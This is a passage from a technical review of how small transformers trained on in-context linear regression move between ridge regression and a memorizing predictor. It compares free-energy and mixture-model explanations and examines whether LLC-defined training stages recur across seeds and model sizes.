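As $M$ rises 16-fold, the number of sequences per task at the critical time stays between about 73,000 and 164,000, varying much less than the critical time itself. The results of Panwar and colleagues do not fit a fixed number of sequences per task at which a network starts to specialize, though this range might suggest one. With their default settings, a network with 2,048 tasks sees only about 16,000 sequences per task in the entire run, yet their network had already moved away from ridge at that $M$.

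The learning rate complicates comparisons of these step counts because it rises until step 50,000, and all the critical times in the table come before that. Adam's steps grow with the learning rate, so a thousand steps at the critical time for $M = 256$ can move the weights much further than a thousand steps at the critical time for $M = 16$. The critical time for $M = 128$ is 5.7 times as late as for $M = 16$ when measured in steps, but about 33 times as late when each step is weighted by its learning rate.

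The schedule alone cannot cause the turn. All the networks had the same schedule and initial weights, yet they turned at different steps, and those with 1,024 or more tasks showed no clear turn. The rising rate could still bring the turn forward or delay it. To measure how the critical time depends on $M$, researchers would need runs in which the rate becomes constant before the turn.

### Measuring the shift on one scale

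Wurgaft and colleagues measured the same shift with one number for each checkpoint. Let $d_{\text{gen}}$ be the distance from the network's predictions to those of the general predictor, which is ridge in the regression problem. Let $d_{\text{mem}}$ be the distance to the memorizing predictor, and $d_0$ the distance between the two predictors. The relative distance is

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d_{\text{gen}} - d_{\text{mem}}}{d_0}\right).$$

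The relative distance is 0 when the network matches the general predictor and 1 when it matches the memorizing predictor. For example, if the predictors are 2 apart and the network is 0.5 from the general one and 1.6 from the memorizing one, the relative distance is 0.225.

On the group's map for regression, this number starts nearer to 0 at middle values of $M$ and later moves towards 1, which reproduces transient ridge. The maps for their other two problems, classification and an urn problem, have the same layout. In the urn problem, the network sees balls drawn from one of $M$ urns, each with its own mix of ball types, and predicts the next draw.

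The relative distance alone may not show how well either predictor describes the network. A network that is equally far from both has a relative distance of 0.5, whether it lies halfway between them or far from both. This matters most at the start of training, when the network predicts the mean and resembles neither predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also report the absolute distances, and they analyze only the period after the mean stops describing the network well. They find that this period begins very early.

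Their more detailed timing results come from the urn problem. When they plotted the relative distance against a power of training time, it rose along an S-shaped curve and changed fastest near the boundary between the two predictors. The delay before the shift grows faster than linearly with $M$. They dated the shift by the step at which the relative distance reached 0.5. The critical time comes earlier, when the model starts to depart from the general solution, so the values of the two measurements are not directly comparable.

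In the urn problem, networks trained at high task diversity also moved slowly towards the memorizing predictor, as measured by relative distance. Wurgaft and colleagues contrast this with the finding of Raventós and colleagues that regression networks above the threshold only move closer to ridge. The results could differ because the problems differ, or because the movement in the earlier experiments was too slow to notice. If regression networks drift in a similar way, those that seem to stay at ridge are also in a transient state that outlasts the experiment.

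### No regression run in the opposite order

In the main results of these four studies, no network trained on linear regression first matches the memorizing predictor and later changes to ridge.

The opposite order occurs in other problems. Transformers that learn modular arithmetic from a fixed set of examples can memorize those examples first and find a general method much later, an effect known as grokking. Carroll and colleagues point out that the memorizing and general solutions have equal loss in that case. In regression, moving from the memorizing predictor to ridge would increase the training loss.

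### The local learning coefficient at finite $M$

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at checkpoints throughout training for every $M$. Except at very small $M$, all the LLC curves have an early plateau. They suggest that the network predicts without using the context during this plateau, as it does between LR1 and LR2 at $M = \infty$. The lack of a plateau makes sense for a single task, because the best prediction doesn't require the context.

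After the plateau, most of the LLC curves broadly follow the $M = \infty$ curve. The clearest exceptions are at some of the lower intermediate values of $M$, where the LLC spikes around the critical time. A network that moves away from ridge regression at that time therefore seems to need more precise weights than one that stays with it.

At higher intermediate $M$, the spike is weaker or absent, although the LLC stays above the $M = \infty$ curve until the end of training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the late decline in the LLC, which occurs in all the networks, may hide the spike, because the critical time at these values of $M$ falls near or during that decline.

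The decline resembles LR3 and LR4. In those stages, Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights in the last normalization layer went to zero. This layer rescales the network's internal vector before the network computes its prediction, so the prediction came to depend on only a few of the vector's 64 dimensions. Weights that affect only the other dimensions then hardly matter, which could explain part of the fall in the LLC. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar collapse possible in their networks, but their evidence is the shape of the LLC curve rather than the weights.

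Their runs do help test whether the learning rate schedule causes the late decline. They describe the decline as coming towards the end of training, and they held the learning rate constant for the last two thirds of training. No change in the rate at that time could therefore have caused the decline, although it could be a slow response to the earlier rise in the rate.

The curves for small $M$ are less reliable because Carroll and colleagues used the same sampling settings for all the networks, and some chains from the final checkpoints at small $M$ had not settled when sampling stopped. In their tests, the drift within a chain was below 2% of the estimate for 22 of 25 checkpoints.

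### How much of the five-stage picture carries over

| At $M = \infty$ | At finite $M$ |
|---|---|
| LR1: predicts without the context | The network approaches the mean task. There is no early LLC plateau at very small $M$. |
| LR2: learns to use the context, approaching ridge | The network moves towards ridge at intermediate and high $M$, and directly to the memorizing predictor at low $M$. |
| No equivalent | At intermediate $M$, the network leaves ridge for the memorizing predictor, in some runs with a spike in the LLC. |
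| LR3 and LR4: the LLC falls | The LLC falls late in training at every $M$. A collapse of weights is plausible but unconfirmed. |
| LR5: the LLC rises slightly | Carroll and colleagues describe no matching stage. |

This sequence of stages holds best when the number of training tasks, $M$, is high, where the local learning coefficient (LLC) curves follow the one for $M = \infty$. At low $M$, the start of the sequence changes because there is less to learn after the mean task, and the network no longer moves toward ridge regression next.

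At intermediate $M$, the account of stages omits a change of method that is large compared with the later stages at $M = \infty$. The two predictors differ by about 0.9 in training loss near $M = 362$, whereas the loss falls by a total of 0.12 in LR3 and LR4, though those stages come from an easier problem.

The LLC would not always reveal this change as a separate stage. When the LLC spikes, the procedure of Hoogland and colleagues would place a boundary at the spike's maximum. In a run with a higher intermediate $M$, however, the network can leave ridge while its LLC declines without a spike, and the procedure might then put no boundary near the turn. The OOD loss still shows the turn, but measuring that loss requires already knowing which distribution the training tasks came from.

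## Explaining the order by a trade-off between loss and complexity

At intermediate task diversity, a network's predictions first approach those of ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss, and later move away from them. Panwar and colleagues suggested that ridge comes first because training favours simple solutions, but this doesn't explain why the network would later move away from the simpler solution. Carroll and colleagues propose that accuracy and simplicity both matter throughout training, but that accuracy matters relatively more as training goes on. They take the form of this trade-off from a theorem by Watanabe about Bayesian inference.

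### Watanabe's free energy formula

Bayesian inference does not settle on one set of weights. It starts from a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over all possible weights and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data, which gives the posterior. Let $\ell_n(w)$ be the average negative log likelihood of $n$ observations. With Gaussian noise, this is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The posterior probability of a region $U$ of weight space is proportional to

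$$Z_n(U) = \int_U \exp\left(-n\,\ell_n(w)\right)\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

and the free energy of the region is $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$. The lower the free energy, the more probable the region.

Suppose that $U$ surrounds a local minimum $w^*$. Weights whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum contribute almost nothing to the integral. $Z_n(U)$ is therefore roughly $\exp(-n\ell_n(w^*))$ times the volume of the weights within $1/n$ of the minimum. By the volume law that defines the local learning coefficient (LLC), this volume is about $c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives

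$$F_n(U) \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n - \log c.$$

Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula under certain technical conditions. The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes complexity, as measured by the LLC $\lambda$. The remaining terms, which include a contribution from the prior probability of the region, grow more slowly than $\log n$ or stay constant.

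### When the posterior moves

Compare a simple solution with LLC $\lambda_s$ and a complex one with a higher LLC $\lambda_c$, whose loss is lower by $\delta$. If the lower-order terms cancel, the free energies are equal when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\lambda_c - \lambda_s}{\delta}.$$

The left side grows without limit as $n$ increases, so the simple solution is more probable at first and the complex one later. The table shows this for invented LLCs of 50 and 80 and an invented loss gap of 0.01.

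| Observations $n$ | Cost of the simple solution's higher loss, $0.01n$ | Cost of the complex solution's higher LLC, $30\log n$ | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 207 | simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | simple |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 345 | complex |

Halving the loss gap to 0.005 moves the switch from about 31,000 to about 67,000 observations. Doubling the difference in LLC instead has the same effect, because the switch point depends only on the ratio of the LLC difference to the loss gap.

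The switch is abrupt. Near $n = 31{,}000$, each observation adds about 0.009 to the log-odds of the complex solution, so its probability rises from 1% to 99% within about 1,000 observations. Carroll and colleagues call this process Bayesian internal model selection.

### Three routes as the number of tasks grows

To apply the formula to regression, Carroll and colleagues treat ridge and the memorizing predictor as the two competing solutions. As the number of tasks $M$ grows, the two predictors converge, so the loss gap shrinks. They also expect the LLC of the memorizing solution to rise, because that solution depends on more tasks. The numbers in the next table are again invented, and ridge has an LLC of 50 throughout.

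| Number of tasks | Loss gap | LLC of the memorizing solution | Where the posterior switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.02 | 30 | no switch, since memorizing is better on both counts |
| Intermediate | 0.01 | 80 | about 31,000 observations |
| Many | 0.001 | 200 | about 2.2 million observations |

If training follows the posterior, a network trained on few tasks should go directly to the memorizing predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, it should approach ridge first and then turn toward the memorizing predictor, and this turn should come later for larger $M$. With many tasks, training ends before the turn, and the network stays near ridge. Carroll and colleagues observed all three courses. Since both quantities change smoothly with $M$, the transition from one course to the next should be gradual.

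### Measuring the two quantities

The group then checked whether the loss and the LLC change with $M$ in this way. They calculated the loss of both formulas on the training distribution for each $M$ and confirmed that the gap between them shrinks as $M$ increases. The losses of the fully trained networks agreed with these values on both sides of the threshold.

An exact formula has no single LLC, because the LLC depends on the network that computes the formula. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC of the networks at the end of training. They use the estimate for the network trained at $M = \infty$ as the LLC of ridge, and the estimates at high $M$ converge to this value. At low $M$, where the networks memorize, the LLC starts below the ridge value, rises with $M$, and exceeds it from around the value of $M$ where transient ridge begins.

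The position of this crossing is the strongest evidence for the explanation. With lower-order terms left out, the posterior can pass through ridge only if memorizing has the higher LLC. If the crossing had come at a much larger $M$, networks would have passed through ridge at values of $M$ where the formula rules it out.

But the estimates at low $M$ are the least certain because some of their sampling chains had not settled. This tends to make estimates too low, which would exaggerate the rise with $M$. Most chains also failed the Geweke diagnostic, a standard test that compares the beginning and end of a chain. Carroll and colleagues disregarded this result because the test flagged trends too small to matter.

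The other premise, that memorizing has a much higher LLC when there are many tasks, remains untested because no network above the threshold memorizes.

### Where the formula and the runs disagree

The LLC of the memorizing networks levels off above $M = 32$. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that these networks may only partly approximate the memorizing predictor.

The levelling off also makes the timing hard to explain. Between $M = 32$ and $M = 128$, the critical time grows more than fourfold, but a rough count of the wrong tasks that remain plausible after each example suggests that the loss gap shrinks by only about a fifth. If $n$ is proportional to the number of steps, the difference in LLC would have to more than triple to explain this delay. With the memorizing LLC nearly level, the difference could grow that much only if the memorizing and ridge LLCs were very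 close at $M = 32$.

The $n$ in the formula cannot be the number of training sequences. Near $M = 362$, the two predictors differ by about 0.9 in training loss. If their LLCs differed by 100, the posterior would switch after about 700 sequences, which is less than one batch of 1,024. Converting squared error into a log likelihood would make the switch even earlier. But with 128 tasks, where the loss gap is larger, the network turned from one predictor toward the other only after 15 million sequences. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions, with training time in place of $n$.

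The formula also predicts that every finite $M$ eventually leads to memorization, because $n/\log n$ eventually exceeds any fixed ratio. In the experiments, networks above the threshold stayed near ridge until training ended. This could be due to limited capacity, too little training, or a real difference between training and Bayesian inference. Raventós and colleagues called the behavior above the threshold "non-Bayesian" in-context learning, because the networks do not use the best predictor for their training tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest "non-Bayesian pre-training" instead, because the weights do not follow the posterior as data accumulate.

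The formula also assumes that both solutions are local minima of the loss, which may not hold for ridge. At finite $M$, a predictor's training loss exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to its squared distance from the memorizing predictor. Ridge can therefore be a local minimum only if no small change in the weights moves its predictions straight towards those of the memorizing predictor, since such a change would lower the loss. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the solutions governing the turn may not be the ones where the networks end up. Early, rough versions of the two predictors could be competing instead, and their LLCs would be harder to measure.

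Gradient training follows the slope of the loss from one starting point, whereas the posterior compares all regions of weight space at once. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work on small autoencoders, in which both Bayesian inference and gradient descent moved rapidly between ways of encoding the data, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. The connection between the posterior and gradient training is unproven for larger networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of problems for mathematicians, lists as a central open question whether this geometric theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

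Bai and Huang calculated a free energy for a simpler case, their linear attention model, and it predicted the training and test errors after long training well. This free energy depends on the particular training data and concerns the end of training, so their result does not test whether networks pass through solutions in the order that Watanabe's formula gives.

### Falls in the LLC

The formula in its simplest form also cannot account for stages in which the LLC falls. Suppose that the posterior moves from solution A to solution B as the number of observations grows from $n_1$ to $n_2$. Let $\delta = \ell_A - \ell_B$ be the fall in loss and $\Delta = \lambda_B - \lambda_A$ the rise in LLC. Without the lower-order terms, A is more probable at $n_1$ and B at $n_2$ only if

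$$\delta\,\frac{n_1}{\log n_1} < \Delta < \delta\,\frac{n_2}{\log n_2}.$$

Since $n/\log n$ is larger at $n_2$, $\delta$ must be positive, which means $\Delta$ must be positive too. Every such move therefore lowers the loss and raises the LLC.

LR1 and LR2 fit this pattern. In LR3 and LR4, however, the loss and the estimated LLC both fall. A solution with lower loss and lower LLC has lower free energy at every $n$, so the formula is consistent with the solution the network ends up with but doesn't explain why it reached a different one first. The late decline in LLC that Carroll and colleagues found at every $M$ raises the same problem.

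Both groups point to the lower-order terms as a possible explanation. Suppose two solutions have equal loss, with LLCs of 80 and 50, and the constant in the free energy is 300 higher for the one with the lower LLC. This could happen if the prior made its region less probable by a factor of $e^{300}$. The free energies are then equal when $30\log n = 300$, or $n \approx 22{,}000$. For larger $n$, the posterior moves to the solution with the lower LLC. A difference of 300 is not extreme in a space with 51,717 weights, where it amounts to a factor of about 1.006 per weight.

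The same reasoning applies to grokking, where a model moves from memorizing to a general method that has about the same training loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that when losses are comparable, the difference in LLC, multiplied by $\log n$, eventually dominates, so the solution with the lower LLC becomes more probable.

So far, this is only a possible explanation for LR3 and LR4. If its constants can be chosen freely, the formula can produce a rise or a fall in the LLC at almost any time, and Carroll and colleagues leave measuring these terms in neural networks to future work. The path of training may also matter, because a network changes its weights in small steps and could reach a low-loss region at one point, then drift slowly to a more degenerate part of it. The posterior, which depends on the data and the prior, doesn't involve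 such a path.

### A mixture of the two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues propose a similar trade-off that makes no reference to the geometry of the weights. They model the network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorizing predictor and the general one, which is ridge in the regression problem:

$$\hat y = p\,\hat y^{\text{mem}} + (1-p)\,\hat y^{\text{gen}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

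The weight $p$ is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor. Its log-odds after $N$ training steps are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \log 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta\right),$$

where $\Delta L$ is the loss of the general predictor minus that of the memorizing one on the training distribution. $K$ measures the complexity of each predictor, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers.

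The first term, the evidence for memorizing, would grow in proportion to the number of observations for an ideal Bayesian learner, but neural networks learn less from each observation. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss approaches its limit as a power law, with an excess of $A/N^\alpha$ after $N$ steps. Adding up this excess over training gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which they use as the effective number of observations. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, 100 times as many steps would provide only 10 times as much evidence. The timing in Carroll and colleagues' runs requires some slowdown of this kind.

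The second term comes from a prior that favours predictors with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so the group estimated it by compressing the Python code for each predictor, along with any data it needs, with four compression programs and taking the smallest file. Unlike the file for ridge, the memorizing predictor's file grows with $M$ because it includes a table of all the training tasks.

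The standard prior probability of a predictor is $2^{-K}$, which would make memorizing almost impossible. A table of 128 tasks in eight dimensions has 1,024 coefficients, or about 33,000 bits if each takes 32 bits. The exponent $\beta$ reduces this penalty to a size that fits the networks. The theory behind the prior does not give a value for $\beta$, so the fitted penalty partly describes the results.

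The turning point $N^*$ is the step at which both predictors have equal weight. Setting $\eta = 0$ and writing $C(M)$ for the whole complexity term gives

$$N^* = \left(\frac{C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

$N^*$ grows faster than linearly with $M$ because adding tasks raises the numerator and shrinks $\Delta L$, and the exponent is greater than 1. As $\Delta L$ approaches zero, $N^*$ goes to infinity, so a network can appear to stay at the ridge solution permanently even if it has enough capacity to memorize.

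### How well the mixture fits

Wurgaft and colleagues studied 72 settings across regression, classification and the urn problem, varying the dimension, context length and feed-forward width. For each setting, they trained 11 networks with $M$ from 4 to 4,096. They fitted the three numbers to the networks' predictions at 80% of the combinations of $M$ and training time, and kept the rest for testing. In regression, the mixture explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on average. Its weight $p$ correlated at 0.99 with the measured relative distance, which they had not used in the fit.

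The correlation is more informative, because at high $M$ the two predictors give such similar answers that almost any weight would fit. Removing any one of the three numbers from the model also made the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, for example, the model memorized much too quickly.

The held-out combinations mostly test interpolation, since they come from the same grid as the fitted ones. The group also ran a harder test, extending training on the urn problem to 2 million steps for $M = 256$ and 10 million for $M = 512$. Both networks departed from the predicted times, and the group reports that progress towards memorizing slowed late in training.

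At a constant learning rate, some networks also levelled off before they reached the memorizing predictor, whereas in the model $p$ should approach 1. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought the curves closer to the prediction, but not reliably. In regression, it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not account for this.

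Their complexity measure failed in classification with 16 dimensions, which shows that a short program is not always easy for a transformer to implement. The code for copying a label from the context is about as short as the code for memorizing a few items, but the transformers memorized far more readily. The group multiplied the file size of the general predictor by five in these settings to restore the fit.

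The group saw the same slow drift towards memorizing in regression networks with $M = 256$ and $M = 512$ as in the urn problem. They take this as refuting the claim by Raventós and colleagues about networks above the threshold. However, these networks were approaching both predictors, and the memorizing one faster. For example, suppose that the predictors are 1.5 apart, and that a network's distance from ridge falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 1.6 to 1.45. The relative distance rises from 0.13 to 0.15, although the network is now closer to ridge. This evidence is consistent with a very slow move towards memorizing, but it does not show that any of these networks would eventually leave ridge.

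### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts explain why ridge comes first at intermediate $M$ and why adding tasks delays the turn away from it. Wurgaft and colleagues also predict the size of the change at each step, while Carroll and colleagues predict only its direction. But Carroll and colleagues measure complexity in the trained network itself, without fitting it to the behaviour they want to explain.

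The accounts differ in how strongly the time of the switch should depend on the loss gap. Halving the gap slightly more than doubles this time under Watanabe's formula, but multiplies it by $2^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ under the mixture, which is 4 if $\alpha = 0.5$. Researchers could test this by giving the early predictions in each sequence less weight in the loss, which would shrink the gap. Both predictors would keep their formulas, since each is the best choice at every position separately. The test would need $\alpha$ from other runs, and it assumes that training steps are proportional to $n$ in Watanabe's formula. If effective observations accumulate more slowly than steps, Watanabe's formula could also produce a larger delay.

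Changing the network's width would test the measures of complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feed-forward networks memorize more, and they fit this with a smaller $\beta$. Their model cannot predict the effect, because the compressed code is the same for every width. The LLC can differ between widths, and researchers could measure it separately. If the difference in LLC between memorizing and ridge shrinks enough in wider networks to explain their earlier turn to memorizing, that would support Carroll and colleagues' account.

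The measures may also be related. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the LLC with minimum description length, which ranks models by how briefly they can encode the data. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that measures such as the LLC could improve their assumption about what is complex for a transformer.

The mixture does not help explain LR3 and LR4. Those stages occur at $M = \infty$, where the model has only one predictor to choose and its compressed code never changes, so any explanation of them has to involve the weights.

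## Which stages recur across seeds and model sizes

The claim that the same stages recur can mean that networks go through the same changes in the same order, that they do so at about the same training steps, or that they undergo the same internal changes. Two runs can agree in one of these ways and differ in the others.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues have become more cautious about how far their stages generalize. In the first version of their paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), they described the constant order of stages in their regression runs as a strong form of universality, and conjectured that development would stay "macroscopically simple" in much larger models. In the 2025 version, they do not claim that the changes they observed are universal. They present their two settings as case studies and note that transformers with other architectures, data,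 training algorithms or hyperparameters may develop differently.

### The order of stages in five seeds

Hoogland and colleagues trained their small regression transformer five times at $M = \infty$, each time with different initial weights and batch order. The LLC curve showed LR1 to LR5 in all five runs, with very little variation between runs. This is the best evidence that the order of the stages does not depend on the random seed.

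Five runs that all show the five stages can rule out only fairly low rates of recurrence. If 55% of seeds produced all five stages, all five runs would show them about 5% of the time. If 87% of seeds did, this would happen about half the time.

The five runs have LLC curves of the same shape. The researchers linked most of the stages in the main run to changes in the network's predictions and weights, and they describe those interpretations as specific to that run. It is an inference that the networks trained from the other four seeds learn the same things in the same order.

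The inference is fairly safe for LR1 and LR2 because the loss curves of the five runs also agree. No network can get its loss much below 4.125 without using the context, so a similar drop in each run means that each network learned to use it. The loss barely changes during LR3 and LR4, so it provides no similar evidence for those stages.

The repeated runs give LR5 some support. In the main run, its rise in LLC is smaller than the noise between repeated estimates, but LLC rises at the end of all five runs. If a final rise and a final fall were equally likely, this would happen by chance once in 32 times. However, the learning rate approaches zero at the end of every run, so the schedule could be causing the rise. The group also cautions that late training varies more between seeds than early training does, both in these models and in their language models.

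Different seeds are also more likely to give similar results at $M = \infty$ than at finite $M$. Ridge regression is the only optimal predictor there, so the seed cannot determine which of two solutions a network learns. Results are more likely to differ between seeds near the task diversity threshold, where a network may stay close to ridge or move away from it.

The paper's appendix says that the group trained a single seed for each choice of architecture and optimizer settings, which seems to contradict the five runs in the table of settings (seeds 0 to 4). The sentence probably refers to the extra runs at finite $M$, because the text goes on to describe models with the same initial weights and different sets of tasks.

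### How closely the timing agrees

There is less evidence about when the stages occur. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues wrote that the stage boundaries vary slightly between runs, but the 2025 version of the paper gives no range or standard deviation for them. The published boundary times all come from the run with seed 1.

Checkpoint spacing limits the precision of any comparison between seeds. Around step 1,000, neighbouring checkpoints are about 15% apart, so a boundary could move by more than 100 steps undetected. Later checkpoints are evenly spaced about 5,000 steps apart, which is 4% of the step count at the third boundary and under 2% at the fourth. Smoothing the LLC curve adds further uncertainty.

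Dating the stages of a single run by a different method is another way to judge the precision. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues also applied PCA to the seed 1 network's predictions during training. They looked for steps at which the path turned sharply or curved around a fixed point in every pairwise plot of the first three principal components, and they called such an event a form.

| Stage boundary | Step according to the LLC | Nearest form |
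|---|---|---|
| LR1 to LR2 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| LR2 to LR3 | 40,000 | 34,500 |
| LR3 to LR4 | 126,000 | 106,100 |
| LR4 to LR5 | 320,000 | none nearby |

The group took the forms as support for the first three boundaries. The second and third forms come about 15% earlier than the corresponding LLC boundaries, but the first comes at two and a half times the step of its boundary. The group interpreted another form, at step 168,900 in the middle of LR4, as a possible substage. If two methods differ this much on one run, a 10% difference between seeds would mean little. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

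There are at least two reasons to expect similar timing in the five runs, whatever the stages are. All the runs follow the same learning rate schedule, which could align their timing. Their initial weights also have similar overall sizes. For example, a 64-by-64 matrix has 4,096 random entries, so its overall size varies by only about 1% between seeds. In the solvable models of linear attention, the overall size of the initial weights determines how long the first plateau lasts when all directions share their trainable weights. To find out how much the schedule matters, researchers could move the learning rate peak to a different step and check whether the stage boundaries move with it.

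### Whether the same changes happen inside

Networks with different internal structures can have the same LLC, so researchers have to compare the structures directly. Hoogland and colleagues report little about these structures beyond the main run.

During training, some attention heads settle on a fixed pattern and attend to the same positions whatever the sequence contains. In the main run, some heads always attend to the previous position, to earlier inputs $x$ or to earlier labels $y$. Other runs also contained heads that attend only to their own position. The tendency to form fixed patterns therefore seems to recur, though the set of patterns differs from seed to seed.

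The group's main candidate explanation for the fall in the LLC is the collapse of normalization weights in LR3 and LR4. Their detailed plots of the last normalization layer show the seed 1 network, and the 2025 paper does not report how many of the five seeds had this collapse. The weights plausibly collapsed in all five, since the LLC fell in all five. But the group also lists changes in the embeddings and attention patterns as possible causes, and the contribution of each cause could vary between runs.

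A comparison between seeds would have to ignore differences in numbering. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, and so does reordering the 64 coordinates of the internal vector consistently throughout the network. Because the numbering is arbitrary, researchers can compare how many coordinates survive the collapse in each run, but not which ones. Hoogland and colleagues already plot a suitable measure, the fraction of normalization weights with a size below 0.1, and plotting it for all five seeds would need no new training.

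### The language models vary more

Hoogland and colleagues also trained five seeds of a small language model with two layers of attention and no feed-forward networks. The first four stages appeared in all five runs. In three runs, the last stage (steps 17,000 to 50,000 in the main run) split into two.

The difference in the number of stages between seeds could reflect a real difference between the networks or come from noisy estimates. In the main run, the LLC rises by only 1.77 in the last stage, and the researchers draw no conclusions about a possible split there because the late estimates are so noisy. They also used fewer sampling chains for the additional seeds, which makes those curves less precise. In either case, the number of stages the procedure finds can change between seeds when the LLC is nearly flat.

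One-layer and two-layer language models show that the number of stages can also differ when the networks' behaviour does not. By step 900, both had learned to predict the next token from the current one alone. Both then began to use the positions of tokens and improved on common sequences of three and four tokens. This change coincides with the first LLC boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, because the one-layer model's estimated LLC also falls between steps 400 and 900. The group did not investigate this fall closely.

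Early in training, the two networks therefore learned the same things in the same order and at the same times, but they went through different numbers of LLC stages. A study of whether regression stages recur in deeper networks would need to measure both what the networks learn and their LLC stages.

### Four sizes of regression transformer

Carroll and colleagues repeated their experiments on three smaller transformers. All four networks have two layers. Three have 4 attention heads per layer and widths of 128, 256 and 512, and the fourth has 1 head per layer and a width of 128. The largest has 2.65 million weights. Counting the same way gives about 0.67 million for width 256 and 0.17 million for width 128. The number of heads does not affect the count if the heads divide the width between them.

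All four sizes develop similarly. At intermediate task diversity, the networks approach ridge and later turn towards the memorizing predictor. In this range of $M$, the critical time rises with $M$ at every size. The group also found that the principal components followed remarkably similar curves over time. This is weaker evidence than the OOD losses because PCA can produce artefacts.

The task diversity threshold rises slightly with network size. It is unclear whether this small shift exceeds the variation between seeds, because each combination of size and $M$ has only one run and the tested values of $M$ near the threshold (182, 256, 362) are about a factor of 1.4 apart. Raventós and colleagues also found that the threshold of a 4-layer network rose when they made it wider or deeper.

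The shift in the threshold is small, even though the largest network has about 15 times as many weights as the smallest. Even the smallest has about 60 weights for every coefficient in a set of 362 tasks, which is further evidence that storage alone does not set the threshold. All four networks have the same depth, so comparing them cannot show whether two layers are too few to compute the memorizing predictor.

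A feature that recurs at every network size could also come from the tasks, since every training set starts with the same tasks. For example, the largest network's critical time jumps between $M = 46$ and $M = 64$. If that jump depends on which tasks happen to be numbers 47 to 64, a similar jump could appear at every network size and still disappear with another random draw of tasks.

The random draw of training tasks matters most when the set is small. With 16 tasks in eight dimensions, the squared length of the mean task has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 across draws. The loss of a network that predicts with the mean task therefore varies from draw to draw, and so does how much it could still gain by memorizing the tasks.

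The LLC curves are mostly similar at the four sizes, with what Carroll and colleagues call subtle differences. LLC values are not directly comparable between architectures, so they plot each curve beside the $M = \infty$ curve for the same architecture. They suggest that architectural details may influence how a network develops. To support this, they would need to know how much the curves differ between seeds of one architecture. The two networks of width 128 offer the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether they have one head with 128 dimensions or four heads with 32 each. Among the other networks, the size of each head and of the feed-forward layers changes along with the width.

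The trade-off between loss and complexity implies that networks turn towards memorizing earlier when the LLCs of the two solutions are closer. These runs could also test this, because Carroll and colleagues measured the LLCs and the critical times at all four sizes, but they do not report the comparison.

### The small and the large network at infinite task diversity

Comparing the two groups' main networks at $M = \infty$ covers the widest range of sizes. In both, the LLC rises, pauses early in training, rises again and later declines.

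This comparison cannot show what size does, because the task dimension, batch size, learning rate schedule and LLC settings differ as well.

The networks of Carroll and colleagues may also lack the matrix that combines the outputs of the heads in each layer, another possible difference that neither paper discusses. With the layer sizes that Hoogland and colleagues list, a transformer of width 512 should have about 3.18 million weights. Without this matrix, it would have 2.65 million, the number that Carroll and colleagues give. The same matrix was accidentally missing from the finite-$M$ runs of Hoogland and colleagues.

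The early pause and the late decline appear in both set-ups despite their many differences, so neither depends on one particular dimension, batch size or schedule. But the agreement does not extend to all five stages. Carroll and colleagues describe changes in the LLC separated by brief plateaus but do not list boundaries. They do not report a pause that would divide the decline into LR3 and LR4, or a final rise like LR5.

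In the small network, the decline starts at step 40,000, after about 10 million training sequences. For the large network, Carroll and colleagues say only that the critical times at higher intermediate $M$ fall close to the decline or within it. At $M = 256$, the critical time is step 29,700, after about 30 million sequences. If the decline starts near that point, it starts earlier than in the small network when measured in steps, but later in sequences.

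### Combinations of seed, size and task diversity

The table lists the regression runs most relevant to whether the stages recur, including the 12-layer networks of Panwar and colleagues, which also showed the transient ridge phenomenon.

| Study | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Task diversity $M$ | Runs for each $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 64 | ∞ | 5 |
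| Hoogland and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 64 | 5 values from 16 to 1,048,576 | 1 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 128 | 23 values from 1 to 32,768, and ∞ | 1 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 128 | the same | 1 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 256 | the same | 1 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 512 | the same | 1 |
| Panwar and colleagues | 12 | 8 | 256 | 20 powers of two from 2 to 1,048,576 | 1 |

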